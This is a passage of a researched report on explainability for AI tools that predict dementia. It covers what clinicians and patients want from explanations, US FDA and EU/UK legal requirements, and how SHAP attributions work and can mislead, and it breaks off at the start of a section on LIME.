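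Some clinicians wanted to use the Zurich tool to predict what would happen if they treated the patient differently. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that this could mislead them. If a doctor enters a better kidney result and the risk score falls, she may conclude that treating the kidneys would protect the brain. The model had learned only which measurements tend to occur with the complication, so its score could not show whether the treatment would work.

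### What memory-clinic staff add

van Gils, Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Views of Professionals, Patients, and Care Partners*, surveyed 109 clinicians from European memory clinics in 2020, mostly neurologists and geriatricians. About 81% said they would probably or certainly use a tool that supports diagnosis, and 76% would use one that predicts the course of the disease. The survey was online and voluntary, so it may have attracted people who already liked computer tools.

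The questions covered tools in general, but some of the answers bear on explanations. About 44% of the clinicians said they would be discouraged if they couldn't add important information, such as their own observations. One geriatrician feared getting a result she couldn't use, such as a "64% chance of Alzheimer's disease". Showing how much each input contributed to the prediction would not solve her problem, because she would still not know what to do with the number. In a separate session at a Dutch conference, clinicians rated honesty about what a tool can and cannot do at 4.4 out of 5 for importance to their trust.

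Only two of the 109 clinicians were general practitioners or nursing-home doctors. General practitioners may need more help from an explanation than neurologists, because they see fewer people with dementia and have less access to confirmatory tests. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, make a similar argument about poorer countries, where a doctor often can't order another test or ask a specialist. They add that advice has to match what is available locally, since a tool for deciding which stroke patients should travel by air ambulance is of little use in a region without air ambulances.

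This survey and the three intensive-care studies do not report radiologists' views separately. A radiologist checking a hippocampal volume would presumably want to see how the software outlined the hippocampus on the scan, whereas a neurologist may never open the scan.

*Evaluation and Validation of a Precision Medicine Platform in Neurodegenerative Disease (PROMINENT)* may provide better evidence on memory clinics. Its researchers plan to survey two clinicians, 25 patients and 25 care partners at each of seven European clinics, and to interview some of them in depth. The tool they are studying gives probabilities for both the diagnosis and the underlying pathology.

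### Six questions, answered for one patient

Together, these studies suggest that a report should answer six questions. The table gives example answers for Ruth, a fictional 73-year-old with MCI who had a small stroke four years ago. The tool estimates her chance of developing dementia within three years. All the figures are invented.

| What the clinician asks | Line in Ruth's report |
|---|---|
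| Which inputs drove this result? | Estimated chance of dementia: 58%, compared with an average of 35% for people with MCI in the test group. Low story recall added 14 percentage points, a small hippocampus added 11, and all other inputs together subtracted 2. |
| What was missing? | Ruth has had no amyloid or tau test. The model never considers mood, sleep, hallucinations or medication. |
| How sure is the model? | Of 100 people in the test group with estimates between 50% and 65%, 57 developed dementia within three years. |
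| Does this patient resemble those in the test group? | The test group contained 620 memory-clinic patients aged 55 to 85. Only 11 had had a stroke, so the estimate may be less reliable for Ruth. |
| What would change the answer? | With an average recall score for her age, the estimate would be 44%. This does not mean that improving her memory would lower her risk. |
| What should happen next? | Check hearing and mood, then repeat the recall test. Consider an amyloid test if the result would affect treatment. |

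The line about the test group may matter most for Ruth, because her stroke might explain some of her poor recall and the developers have hardly tested the model on people like her. A neurologist who saw only the first line would probably find the estimate convincing, since low recall and a small hippocampus look like typical early Alzheimer's disease.

Only two of the clinicians' questions are about how the model works, namely what drove the result and what would change it. The developer can answer the others, about missing information, certainty and similar patients, from records of the data and the tests. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* argues that doctors and patients want to understand where the data came from, how well the model performs, and its risk of bias, while mathematical explanations mostly help experts. Adding a heatmap to a tool therefore meets only a small part of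 what clinicians ask for. The FDA also lists what a clinician needs in order to review a recommendation independently.

Clinicians disagree most about the recommended next step. Some of Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted the tool to suggest specific tests. One senior doctor would trust its advice on which patients to see first but not on which drugs to give. Ruth's report recommends only checks and tests. The clinic's staff should write those recommendations, since the model only produces an estimate.

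Six lines may also be too many for a busy clinic. Half of Rahman and colleagues' participants asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. The screen could show the estimate and the warning about strokes first, and the other lines on request. It should also have space for the neurologist's observations, such as Ruth losing track of the conversation.

### What patients and care partners ask for

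van Gils and colleagues also surveyed 50 patients and 46 care partners. About 72% approved of clinicians using a diagnostic tool and 76% approved of a prognostic one, with no significant difference between the two groups. Couples can still disagree. One woman said that her husband approved of a tool that predicts the course of the disease, but she worried that a bleak prediction would depress them both. Many of the patients were highly educated, and only about a quarter had dementia, so the results may not apply to patients with more severe impairment.

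Wurtz, Manchester and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 primary-care patients in New York for *Artificial intelligence as a tool for cognitive impairment screening*. Most were Black or Latinx, and none had a recorded diagnosis of cognitive impairment. The researchers described software that would check medical records or recordings of appointments for signs of impairment. Most participants wanted to be told about the screening beforehand, and many wanted to be able to refuse it. They wanted to know what data the software had used and how the clinician had reached a conclusion. Several feared that insurers could obtain a result, and some would prefer not to know it themselves.

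Some of these patients thought a computer would be more objective than a doctor. People who believe this may be especially likely to accept a wrong result, so they particularly need to hear what the model didn't consider.

For *Design and development of 'Helder in Gesprek'*, a Dutch project, a group that began with four people with dementia ranked possible improvements to memory-clinic appointments. Their top priority was for the clinician to get a complete picture of the person's life, followed by a summary to take home, information tailored to the person, and a discussion of next steps. In *Usability and feasibility of ADappt*, 21 patients rated their need for information at 8.4 out of 10 on average, and 21 care partners rated theirs at 8.9.

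Ruth's doctor could therefore begin by asking whether she wants to hear a prediction. If she does, her summary might read: "Your memory test and brain scan suggest a higher than average chance of dementia in the next three years. We are less sure of this because you have had a stroke. We will check your hearing and repeat the memory test." This leaves out the percentage points, which Ruth probably doesn't want, though her neurologist may. It also gives her daughter a chance to mention that Ruth had slept badly before the test.

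### The "100% trust score"

Some developers ask doctors whether they trust an explanation. In *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer’s Disease*, Al-bakri, Wan Bejuri and colleagues (2025) showed five doctors the output of a model that uses clinical data and MRI. The doctors saw SHAP values for the clinical data, a heatmap for the scan, or both with a written explanation. They rated clarity, clinical relevance, support for decisions, and their confidence in AI-assisted diagnosis.

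Al-bakri and colleagues report a trust score of 100%, defined as the share of doctors who trusted the model. Of the five doctors, one reported full trust and four reported conditional trust, meaning that they understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification. The score counts both groups as trusting the model. If it counted only full trust, it would be 20%.

Five doctors are also too few to support a general claim. Even if they were a random sample of specialists and all five fully trusted the model, the 95% confidence interval for the share of specialists who would fully trust it would be about 48% to 100%. The paper calls the survey a pilot and advises caution because of the sample size. It also describes the doctors' experience inconsistently and lists one of the five as neutral about their confidence in explainable AI.

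A larger survey of the same kind still couldn't establish that the model is trustworthy, because that depends on how often the model is right and whether its explanations are true, not on how much doctors trust it. None of the four ratings measured whether the doctors trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones. If the model had misdiagnosed a patient and given convincing reasons, a doctor who believed it would have raised the score.

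The design of the tool also made its explanations likely to look convincing. The clinical inputs include the CDR, so a clinician's own judgement can appear in the SHAP values as a reason for the diagnosis. For the scans, the developers used only middle slices that clearly show the lateral ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that enlarge as the brain shrinks. The heatmaps highlighted the ventricles, and the doctors confirmed that this matched their expectations. Their agreement is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model relied on ventricle size.

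The doctors' comments are more informative than the score. The doctors found SHAP values hard to understand without further explanation, and three of the five thought the written text could be clearer, especially for non-experts. One pointed out that depression and other psychiatric conditions can also produce abnormal cognitive test results. A developer could address this by having the report state whether anyone has assessed the patient's mood.

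*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a systematic review of ten studies, two of which found that explanations could raise or lower clinicians' trust, depending on the explanations' complexity and coherence. A developer could therefore increase clinicians' trust in a tool by rewriting its explanations, without making its diagnoses more accurate.

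## What the law requires of explanations in the United States and Europe

In the United States, federal law exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device, so these tools don't need government clearance. One condition is that doctors can review the reasons behind a tool's recommendations. European law has no equivalent exemption. Its duties to explain come mainly from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and from data-protection law.

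### The four criteria for exemption in the United States

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets it. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version that was only three weeks old. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria are, because they are in the statute. To be exempt, software must meet all four:

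1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
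4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The ban on analysing images and signals rules out many dementia models. The FDA counts measuring a structure as analysis, so software that only reports the volume of the hippocampus is a device even if it leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, such as the waveform in a heart recording. An EEG is the same kind of recording, though the FDA doesn't mention it. A genetic sequence is also a pattern. However, the FDA accepts software that reads BRCA1 status from a patient's medical record, so a tool could probably use an APOE4 result that a laboratory has already reported.

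How often measurements are taken also matters. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA says measurements from separate clinic visits generally don't form a pattern by themselves. So a tool that compares yearly memory scores should be acceptable, but one that records every pen movement during a drawing test may not be.

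Results from a laboratory test generally count as medical information if the software uses them in line with the test's labelling. Elecsys pTau217, for example, is cleared for people aged 55 and over with cognitive decline. A tool that used the test's results to predict dementia in healthy 50-year-olds would be outside that labelling and might lose the exemption.

Software can give the professional a list of possible diagnoses, tests or treatments, ranked or unranked, but it fails the third criterion if it gives one specific answer. Since January 2026, though, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the agency hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

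The FDA accepts a single diagnosis only when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This condition is important for dementia because many patients have more than one disease. A tool that always answers "Alzheimer's disease" or "not Alzheimer's disease" would have trouble meeting it. A tool that gives a ranked list, including Lewy body disease and vascular damage, has a better chance of exemption and is more useful to a neurologist.

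This policy can also cover estimates of future risk. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Software that estimates dementia risk over three years seems closer to the version the agency would not regulate.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. If a tool sent its recommendations directly to Ruth, the fictional patient with MCI, or to her daughter, it would be a device. Ruth's neurologist can still use an exempt tool and write a summary for her.

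### What the professional must be able to review

Criterion 4 is the one about explanations, and the FDA recommends four kinds of information for meeting it. The table uses invented details to apply them to the tool that assessed Ruth, assuming that the tool takes the size of her hippocampus from a radiologist's report instead of measuring it from the scan.

| What the FDA recommends providing | What Ruth's neurologist might see |
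|---|---|
| The purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients | For neurologists and geriatricians assessing people aged 55 to 85 with MCI. Not for urgent decisions. |
| The required inputs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and what quality they need | Story recall, tested in the patient's first language and with her hearing aids in. Hippocampal size from a radiologist's report less than a year old. |
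| A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results | A statistical model trained on patients from eight clinics and tested on 620 patients from three others. Only 11 people in the test group had had a stroke. |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is known and unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Low recall and a small hippocampus raised the estimate most. Ruth has had no amyloid or tau test, and her stroke makes her unlike most of the test group. |

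Much of this could go in the labelling, but the patient-specific information must appear in the output. The FDA expects plain language even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading the user and suggests putting the most important information first, with more detail available. Some developers may need to test with users to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

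The list covers most of what clinicians asked for in interviews. It doesn't include what would change the software's answer, though a developer could add that to show how the software applied its logic to the patient.

The FDA does not require an interpretable model or a particular explanation method. It lists machine learning among the approaches a developer can summarise. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, notes that the agency focuses on whether the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. Jones Day, another law firm, thinks the agency has relaxed its demands. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, the developer's summary of the general approach now only has to be detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of a recommendation.

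The guidance includes no test of whether an explanation is stable or faithful to the model. A developer could list the wrong inputs as the main reasons for a prediction without either the developer or the neurologist noticing. Strictly speaking, the tool would then fail Criterion 4, because the neurologist would not be reviewing the real basis for the prediction. An interpretable points score avoids this problem because the prediction is calculated directly from the points the neurologist sees.

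Even an accurate explanation may give the neurologist little to review, as when it lists her own CDR memory rating as the main reason.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. A doctor might follow wrong advice, or might fail to act because the software didn't prompt her. The agency says the bias increases in urgent situations, because the user has less time to consider other information. The FDA therefore considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it applies Criterion 4, and software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion.

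Before 2026, software for urgent decisions also failed the third criterion automatically. The 6 January version removed most of the language that said so, but the National Law Review found a remaining passage and suspected an oversight. The 29 January version deleted a leftover reference to urgent decisions.

Urgency would seldom disqualify a tool used in a memory clinic, but it would disqualify one that alerts emergency staff to a possible stroke in a confused patient. A doctor who has enough time to review a recommendation may still not review it, or may miss an error if she does. Experiments on automation bias can test whether this happens, but the guidance assumes that professionals won't rely primarily on the software if they have access to the basis for its recommendations.

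### The mammography example

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a tool fails Criterion 4 even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the findings of her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. The labelling states its purpose, users and patients, and the follow-up decision isn't urgent.

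The FDA would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons taken together. The doctor can't tell which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report. She also isn't told whether the development and validation data were independent or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her patients. Finally, the software gives her no information about the key variables that influenced its recommendations.

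The last reason is the closest the guidance comes to requiring an explanation of a single result. But because the FDA considers the three failures together, it's unclear whether leaving out the key variables would alone be enough to fail.

A dementia tool could easily repeat these mistakes. Suppose the developer says it used thousands of records from ADNI and lists "memory, imaging and medical history" as inputs. A neurologist wouldn't know whether "medical history" includes hallucinations, or how many of the patients had mixed disease. A chart of SHAP values would address only the missing key variables.

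The FDA also accepts explanations that are very different from SHAP values. In one example it accepts, software uses the age and daily step count of a patient with lung disease to suggest follow-up options. The software shows how the patient compares with people of similar age and disease severity, and it warns the doctor if many days of data are missing. A memory clinic could similarly compare a patient's scores with those of people of the same age and education.

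### How four dementia tools would fare

The FDA has classified two versions of a treatment planner for people with cognitive impairment. The other two classifications below are interpretations of the guidance, not FDA decisions.

| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that recommends treatment from the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one plan is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria | It uses medical information, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan |
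| The same planner, but it also analyses PET scans | Device, subject to FDA oversight | It analyses a medical image |
| A classifier that distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on MRI | Device, subject to FDA oversight | It analyses a medical image and gives a specific diagnosis |
| A test that detects cognitive impairment from a recording of speech | Device, subject to FDA oversight | It analyses a signal, like the FDA's example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from coughs or recited sentences |

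No explanation can exempt the last three tools from FDA oversight, because software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt. An MRI classifier remains a device even if its heatmap is perfectly accurate and every neurologist understands it, and so does an interpretable model that takes its measurements directly from a scan. For such tools, the reason to provide an explanation has to be that it improves safety or use.

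Small changes in design can affect whether software counts as a device. Software that reads a radiologist's written finding of hippocampal shrinkage uses medical information, whereas software that finds the shrinkage itself analyses an image. If a product combines both kinds of function, the FDA assesses the device function and not necessarily the rest. For example, if a cleared program measures the hippocampus and a separate points score uses that measurement as the program's labelling allows, the program would be a device but the points score might be exempt.

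A speech tool that works only from a written transcript is harder to classify. It does not analyse sound, but its developer would have to show that accepted medical sources support the relevance of what it measures, such as how often the patient uses vague words. If the product also creates the transcript from a recording, it may be processing a signal.

Exemption gives patients less protection, because the FDA doesn't check the tool's accuracy before doctors start using it. Doctors then depend more heavily on the developer's account of how it validated the tool. The health secretary can bring exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after giving notice and time for comment.

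### What the FDA asks of regulated devices

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint, nonbinding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available. A manufacturer can therefore follow them even if nobody can explain the device's logic.

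The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January 2025, gives more detailed advice on applications for clearance or approval. It recommends that the labelling describe the following, among other things:

- the inputs, and any steps the user must take to prepare them
- what the output means and how to use it
- where the development and test data came from, and how experts established the correct answers
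- performance, with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups
- known limitations, including conditions that were rare in the training data
- any additional metrics or visualisations that give context to the output

For a dementia tool, the account of how experts established the correct answers may be the most informative item. A neurologist should be able to learn from it whether "92% accurate" means agreement with an autopsy, an amyloid test or another doctor's diagnosis. Under the advice on rare conditions, she should also be cautious when a tool trained on only a few people with frontotemporal dementia suggests that diagnosis.

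The FDA says that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence, but could "significantly mislead users" if developers don't design and validate them well for the people who will use them. It therefore says developers should validate them through appropriate testing. That passage doesn't specify what the testing should involve, so the developer has to propose it. An evaluation framework by FDA researchers may help, but it is research that developers aren't required to follow.

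A manufacturer that adds a heatmap to an MRI classifier therefore has more to validate. If users can turn the heatmap on and off, the FDA also wants the manufacturer to describe in its application how switching it might affect their decisions.

The FDA warns that disclosing a serious risk may not be enough to control it. Suppose Ruth's tool gave badly wrong estimates for people who had had strokes. A warning that the test group included only 11 such patients would be accurate, but the agency might still expect the manufacturer to fix the problem or exclude these patients from the tool's intended use.

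Some of the FDA's advice would also help expose shortcuts. The agency notes that shortcuts can affect some groups more than others, especially when the groups' data come from different sites. It recommends testing at several sites and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Testing at three hospitals could reveal that a model relies on one hospital's scanner, but not that it relies on motion blur.

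As part of validation, the agency also wants manufacturers to show that users can understand and apply the information they get from the device. In a usability test, manufacturers could ask neurologists what Ruth's 58% means and whether it accounts for hallucinations. That would be a useful test of communication, but it wouldn't show whether the explanation makes their diagnoses more accurate.

The FDA cites evidence that transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device. Like a trust score, willingness doesn't measure whether people are right to rely on the device.

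The draft also recommends that the public summary of an authorised device describe the type of model, its limitations, the development and validation data, and the statistical confidence of its predictions. The main list of contents for this summary doesn't include the explanations users see or how the manufacturer tested them, so a hospital considering a dementia tool should ask the manufacturer for both.

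The draft is not in force. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, but manufacturers usually have good reason to follow them because the FDA decides on their applications.

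The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces new text or images. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use it. The guidance could affect tools that use a language model to write their explanations.

A separate federal rule, which took effect for decision support in 2025, requires developers of certified electronic health record systems to let users see information about the predictive models they supply, such as the inputs, intended use and validation results. This information describes the model in general rather than its result for a particular patient. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements, which it calls "model card" requirements.

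### The AI Act and European device law

Software that is exempt in the United States may be a device in the European Union. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosis, prediction or prognosis is a device, even if a doctor can review every step. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher.

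A dementia tool's class therefore depends partly on how clinicians use its prediction. If a positive result only leads to an amyloid test, class IIa may be appropriate. If a clinic uses the tool instead of that test to select patients for lecanemab, a false positive could be fatal, which supports a higher class.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Most diagnostic models would meet this condition. If people wrote the rules of a points score entirely by hand, it may not count as AI, and only device law would then apply.

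Article 13 of the act requires the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market ("providers") to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

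The words "where applicable" mean that if a tool produces SHAP values, the instructions should describe them. The article doesn't settle whether a tool that produces no explanations can comply. Its provider could argue that clear information about accuracy and the meaning of the output is enough. A regulator could reply that a neurologist can't interpret "64% chance of Alzheimer's disease" without knowing what it is based on.

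Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but doesn't require any particular kind. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A neurologist who has to justify every disagreement with a tool in writing, but never agreement, may have less freedom to override it than the act is meant to ensure.

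Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. They can ask the organisation that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But this right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Diagnostic devices are high-risk under a different provision, so Article 86 generally doesn't apply to them.

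There may be exceptions, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. If a public health service used dementia scores to ration lecanemab, a patient refused treatment might have a right to an explanation that she wouldn't have for the diagnosis alone.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The 2024 act placed medical devices in the second group.

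In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of regulated products. Articles 13 and 14 would then apply to them only through further rules made under device law. Manufacturers planning around the 2028 date should first check what legislators have done with this proposal.

### Automated decisions and data protection

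The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what this means in case C-203/22. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract that would have cost only about €10 a month.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

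Ruth's report already contains the kind of statement the court suggested: an average recall score would reduce her estimate from 58% to 44%. The court requires the explanation to describe what was actually done, which makes fidelity legally relevant too. An explanation that names the wrong inputs would not meet that requirement.

But this right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a neurologist examines Ruth, considers the estimate and makes her own diagnosis, the decision would normally fall outside that category, provided the neurologist's involvement is genuine. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A clinic that refused further assessment to everyone below a fixed dementia score, with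 no real review by a doctor, could therefore owe those patients an explanation.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI act. In Great Britain, diagnostic software comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The MHRA also co-authored the 2024 transparency principles, which are not binding. Data-protection law gives patients firmer rights. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement must give her information about the decision and allow her to contest it and obtain human intervention. As in the EU, a diagnosis that a neurologist makes herself would usually fall outside these rules.

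### The duties compared

| Duty | Who bears it | Explanation of one case, or information about the model? | Stability test for explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation, Criterion 4 | Developers who want the exemption | Both; the FDA's mammography example fails partly because it omits the key variables | None |
| US draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (not in force) | Manufacturers applying for clearance or approval | Mainly the model; manufacturers should validate any explanations they include | The advice on explanations calls for "appropriate testing" but names no test |
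| US rules on health record software (removal proposed) | Developers of certified record systems | The model | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (not yet applicable) | Providers | Mainly the model; information relevant to explaining outputs "where applicable" | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet applicable) | Providers, who must make oversight possible; hospitals must assign competent people to it | Users must be able to interpret each output, but the article requires no particular explanation | None |
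| EU AI Act, Article 86 (not yet applicable) | Organisations using systems listed in Annex III | One case, but generally not a diagnosis from a medical device | None |
| EU data-protection law, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | One case, if the decision is solely automated and has significant effects | None |
| UK data-protection law | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | Information about the decision, if it is significant and has no meaningful human involvement | None |

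## Choosing an explanation method: how each one works

US and European rules leave the choice of explanation method to the developer. In Alzheimer's research, most developers choose from a few post hoc methods. Menezes and colleagues identified explainability as a theme in 24 studies, of which seven used SHAP, six used LIME, six used Grad-CAM and four used layer-wise relevance propagation. SHAP and LIME usually explain models that use test scores and other measurements, while Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation produce heatmaps of scans.

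Reviews rank explanation methods differently because their search criteria differ. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023) covered 92 studies, 77 of which used imaging, so heatmap methods feature heavily. *Interpreting artificial intelligence models* (Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud, 2024) covered only Alzheimer's studies that used SHAP or LIME, and included 15 that used SHAP, five that used LIME and three that used both.

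SHAP and LIME are popular partly because they are convenient, so their popularity is weak evidence of quality. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease* (Guillén and Frias-Martinez, 2026) notes that software that builds models automatically often includes them.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the inputs

SHAP needs a trained model, one patient's data and a reference group. It calculates how much the patient's prediction differs from the group's average prediction, then divides that difference among the inputs. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is used to share a team's winnings according to what each player adds.

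Suppose a model predicts the risk of dementia from a memory score and hippocampal volume. The average prediction for the reference group is 0.30, and the prediction for the patient is 0.70. The software also calculates what the model would predict if it had only one of the patient's values, usually by filling in the other from members of the reference group. The prediction is 0.60 with her memory score alone and 0.50 with her hippocampal volume alone.

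How much each input adds depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order | Memory score adds | Hippocampal volume adds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory score first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 |
| Hippocampal volume first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.40, which is the difference between 0.70 and 0.30. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is:

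φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, s is the number of inputs in S, and v is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The sum covers every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. If the model has two inputs in total, the fraction is always one half.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so ten inputs have 1,024 sets and 30 have more than a billion. A version called KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, while TreeSHAP uses a shortcut that works for models built from decision trees.

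A SHAP value can differ from the amount the prediction would fall if the input were normal. If the patient's memory score rose to the level of the reference group, her prediction would fall by 0.20, from 0.70 to 0.50, although the SHAP value is 0.25. In Ruth's report the two figures match, since low recall added 14 percentage points and average recall would remove 14. They generally match only when the model adds up a separate effect for each input. SHAP values add up whether the prediction is right or wrong.

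### How the reference group changes SHAP values

The reference group in the example might be research volunteers, many of them healthy. The developer could instead use people referred to a memory clinic, for whom the average prediction is 0.50. Many of them also have poor memory scores, so the patient's score stands out less. Suppose her memory score alone now gives a prediction of 0.62, and her hippocampal volume alone gives 0.66.

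The memory score adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.08. Hippocampal volume adds 0.16 or 0.08, so its value is 0.12. The values now add up to 0.20, and the main reason for the prediction has changed from memory to the hippocampus, even though the patient, the model and the prediction of 0.70 are the same as before.

Both sets of values are correct, but one explains why the patient's risk is higher than the volunteers' and the other why it is higher than other clinic patients'. A neurologist can't tell which comparison is being shown unless the screen names the group, as Ruth's report does by comparing Ruth with other people with MCI.

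### Why correlated inputs have no single correct share

Cognitive tests overlap. Someone who forgets a story will usually forget a list of words too, so the two scores tend to be correlated. Suppose a model uses the story score and ignores the word-list score. It predicts 0.70 for a patient, and its average prediction is 0.30. To calculate SHAP values, the developer has to decide what replaces the story score when the software leaves it out.

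One convention is to draw a replacement at random from the reference group, regardless of the patient's other scores. The story score then gets 0.40, and the word list gets nothing. Another is to estimate the story score from the inputs that remain. If the two tests always agree, the story score can be worked out from the word list, so either test alone gives a prediction of 0.70, and each gets 0.20.

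Both conventions follow the Shapley formula. Random replacement shows which inputs the model uses, but it tests the model on patients who are very unlikely to exist, such as someone who remembers every detail of a story and no words from a list. Estimating the missing score avoids this problem but can credit a test that the model ignores, which is misleading for a neurologist who wants to know what the model relied on. Neither convention shows which test is better evidence of disease.

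Correlation can also distort a ranking. If six memory items each have a value of 0.05, all six will rank below a hippocampal volume with a value of 0.10, even though memory contributes 0.30 in total. Developers can avoid this by reporting one value for each group of related tests. PartitionSHAP, one of the variants that Guillén and Frias-Martinez list, is meant to handle correlated inputs better.

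The problem is hard to avoid in the NACC data that Guillén and Frias-Martinez used, which contain separate CDR ratings for memory, orientation and judgement, and questions about whether the person can pay bills and handle taxes. They trained four models to identify a person's current condition and four to predict it four years ahead. Ratings of cognition and daily function dominated the SHAP values in both groups. The same interview produces the memory and judgement ratings, so how a chart divides credit between them probably means little to a neurologist.

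The records also had gaps, which Guillén and Frias-Martinez filled with the median or most common value, as is standard practice. SHAP then gives the filled-in value an attribution as if someone had measured it, so a chart could list the score from a test the patient never took. The display should mark filled-in values.

SHAP values are also hard to use if the inputs mean little to the reader. In *Transparent EEG Analysis*, Mouazen, Bendaouia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on EEG recordings from 88 people to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and normal ageing. They report 98% accuracy, and SHAP ranked entropy, a measure of how irregular the signal is, as the most influential feature. A neurologist can't easily judge whether an entropy value is plausible for her patient, whereas she can repeat a recall test if the result looks wrong.

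The EEG study also treated each five-second window of a recording as an independent sample, and neighbouring windows overlapped by half. If windows from one person were in both the training and test data, the model could have done well partly by recognising individuals. SHAP might still have ranked entropy first, because it shows that a feature mattered but not why.

### LIME: a simple model of one small neighbourhood

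LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It describes how a model behaves for cases very similar to one patient. Vimbi and colleagues set out the procedure, which has five main steps:

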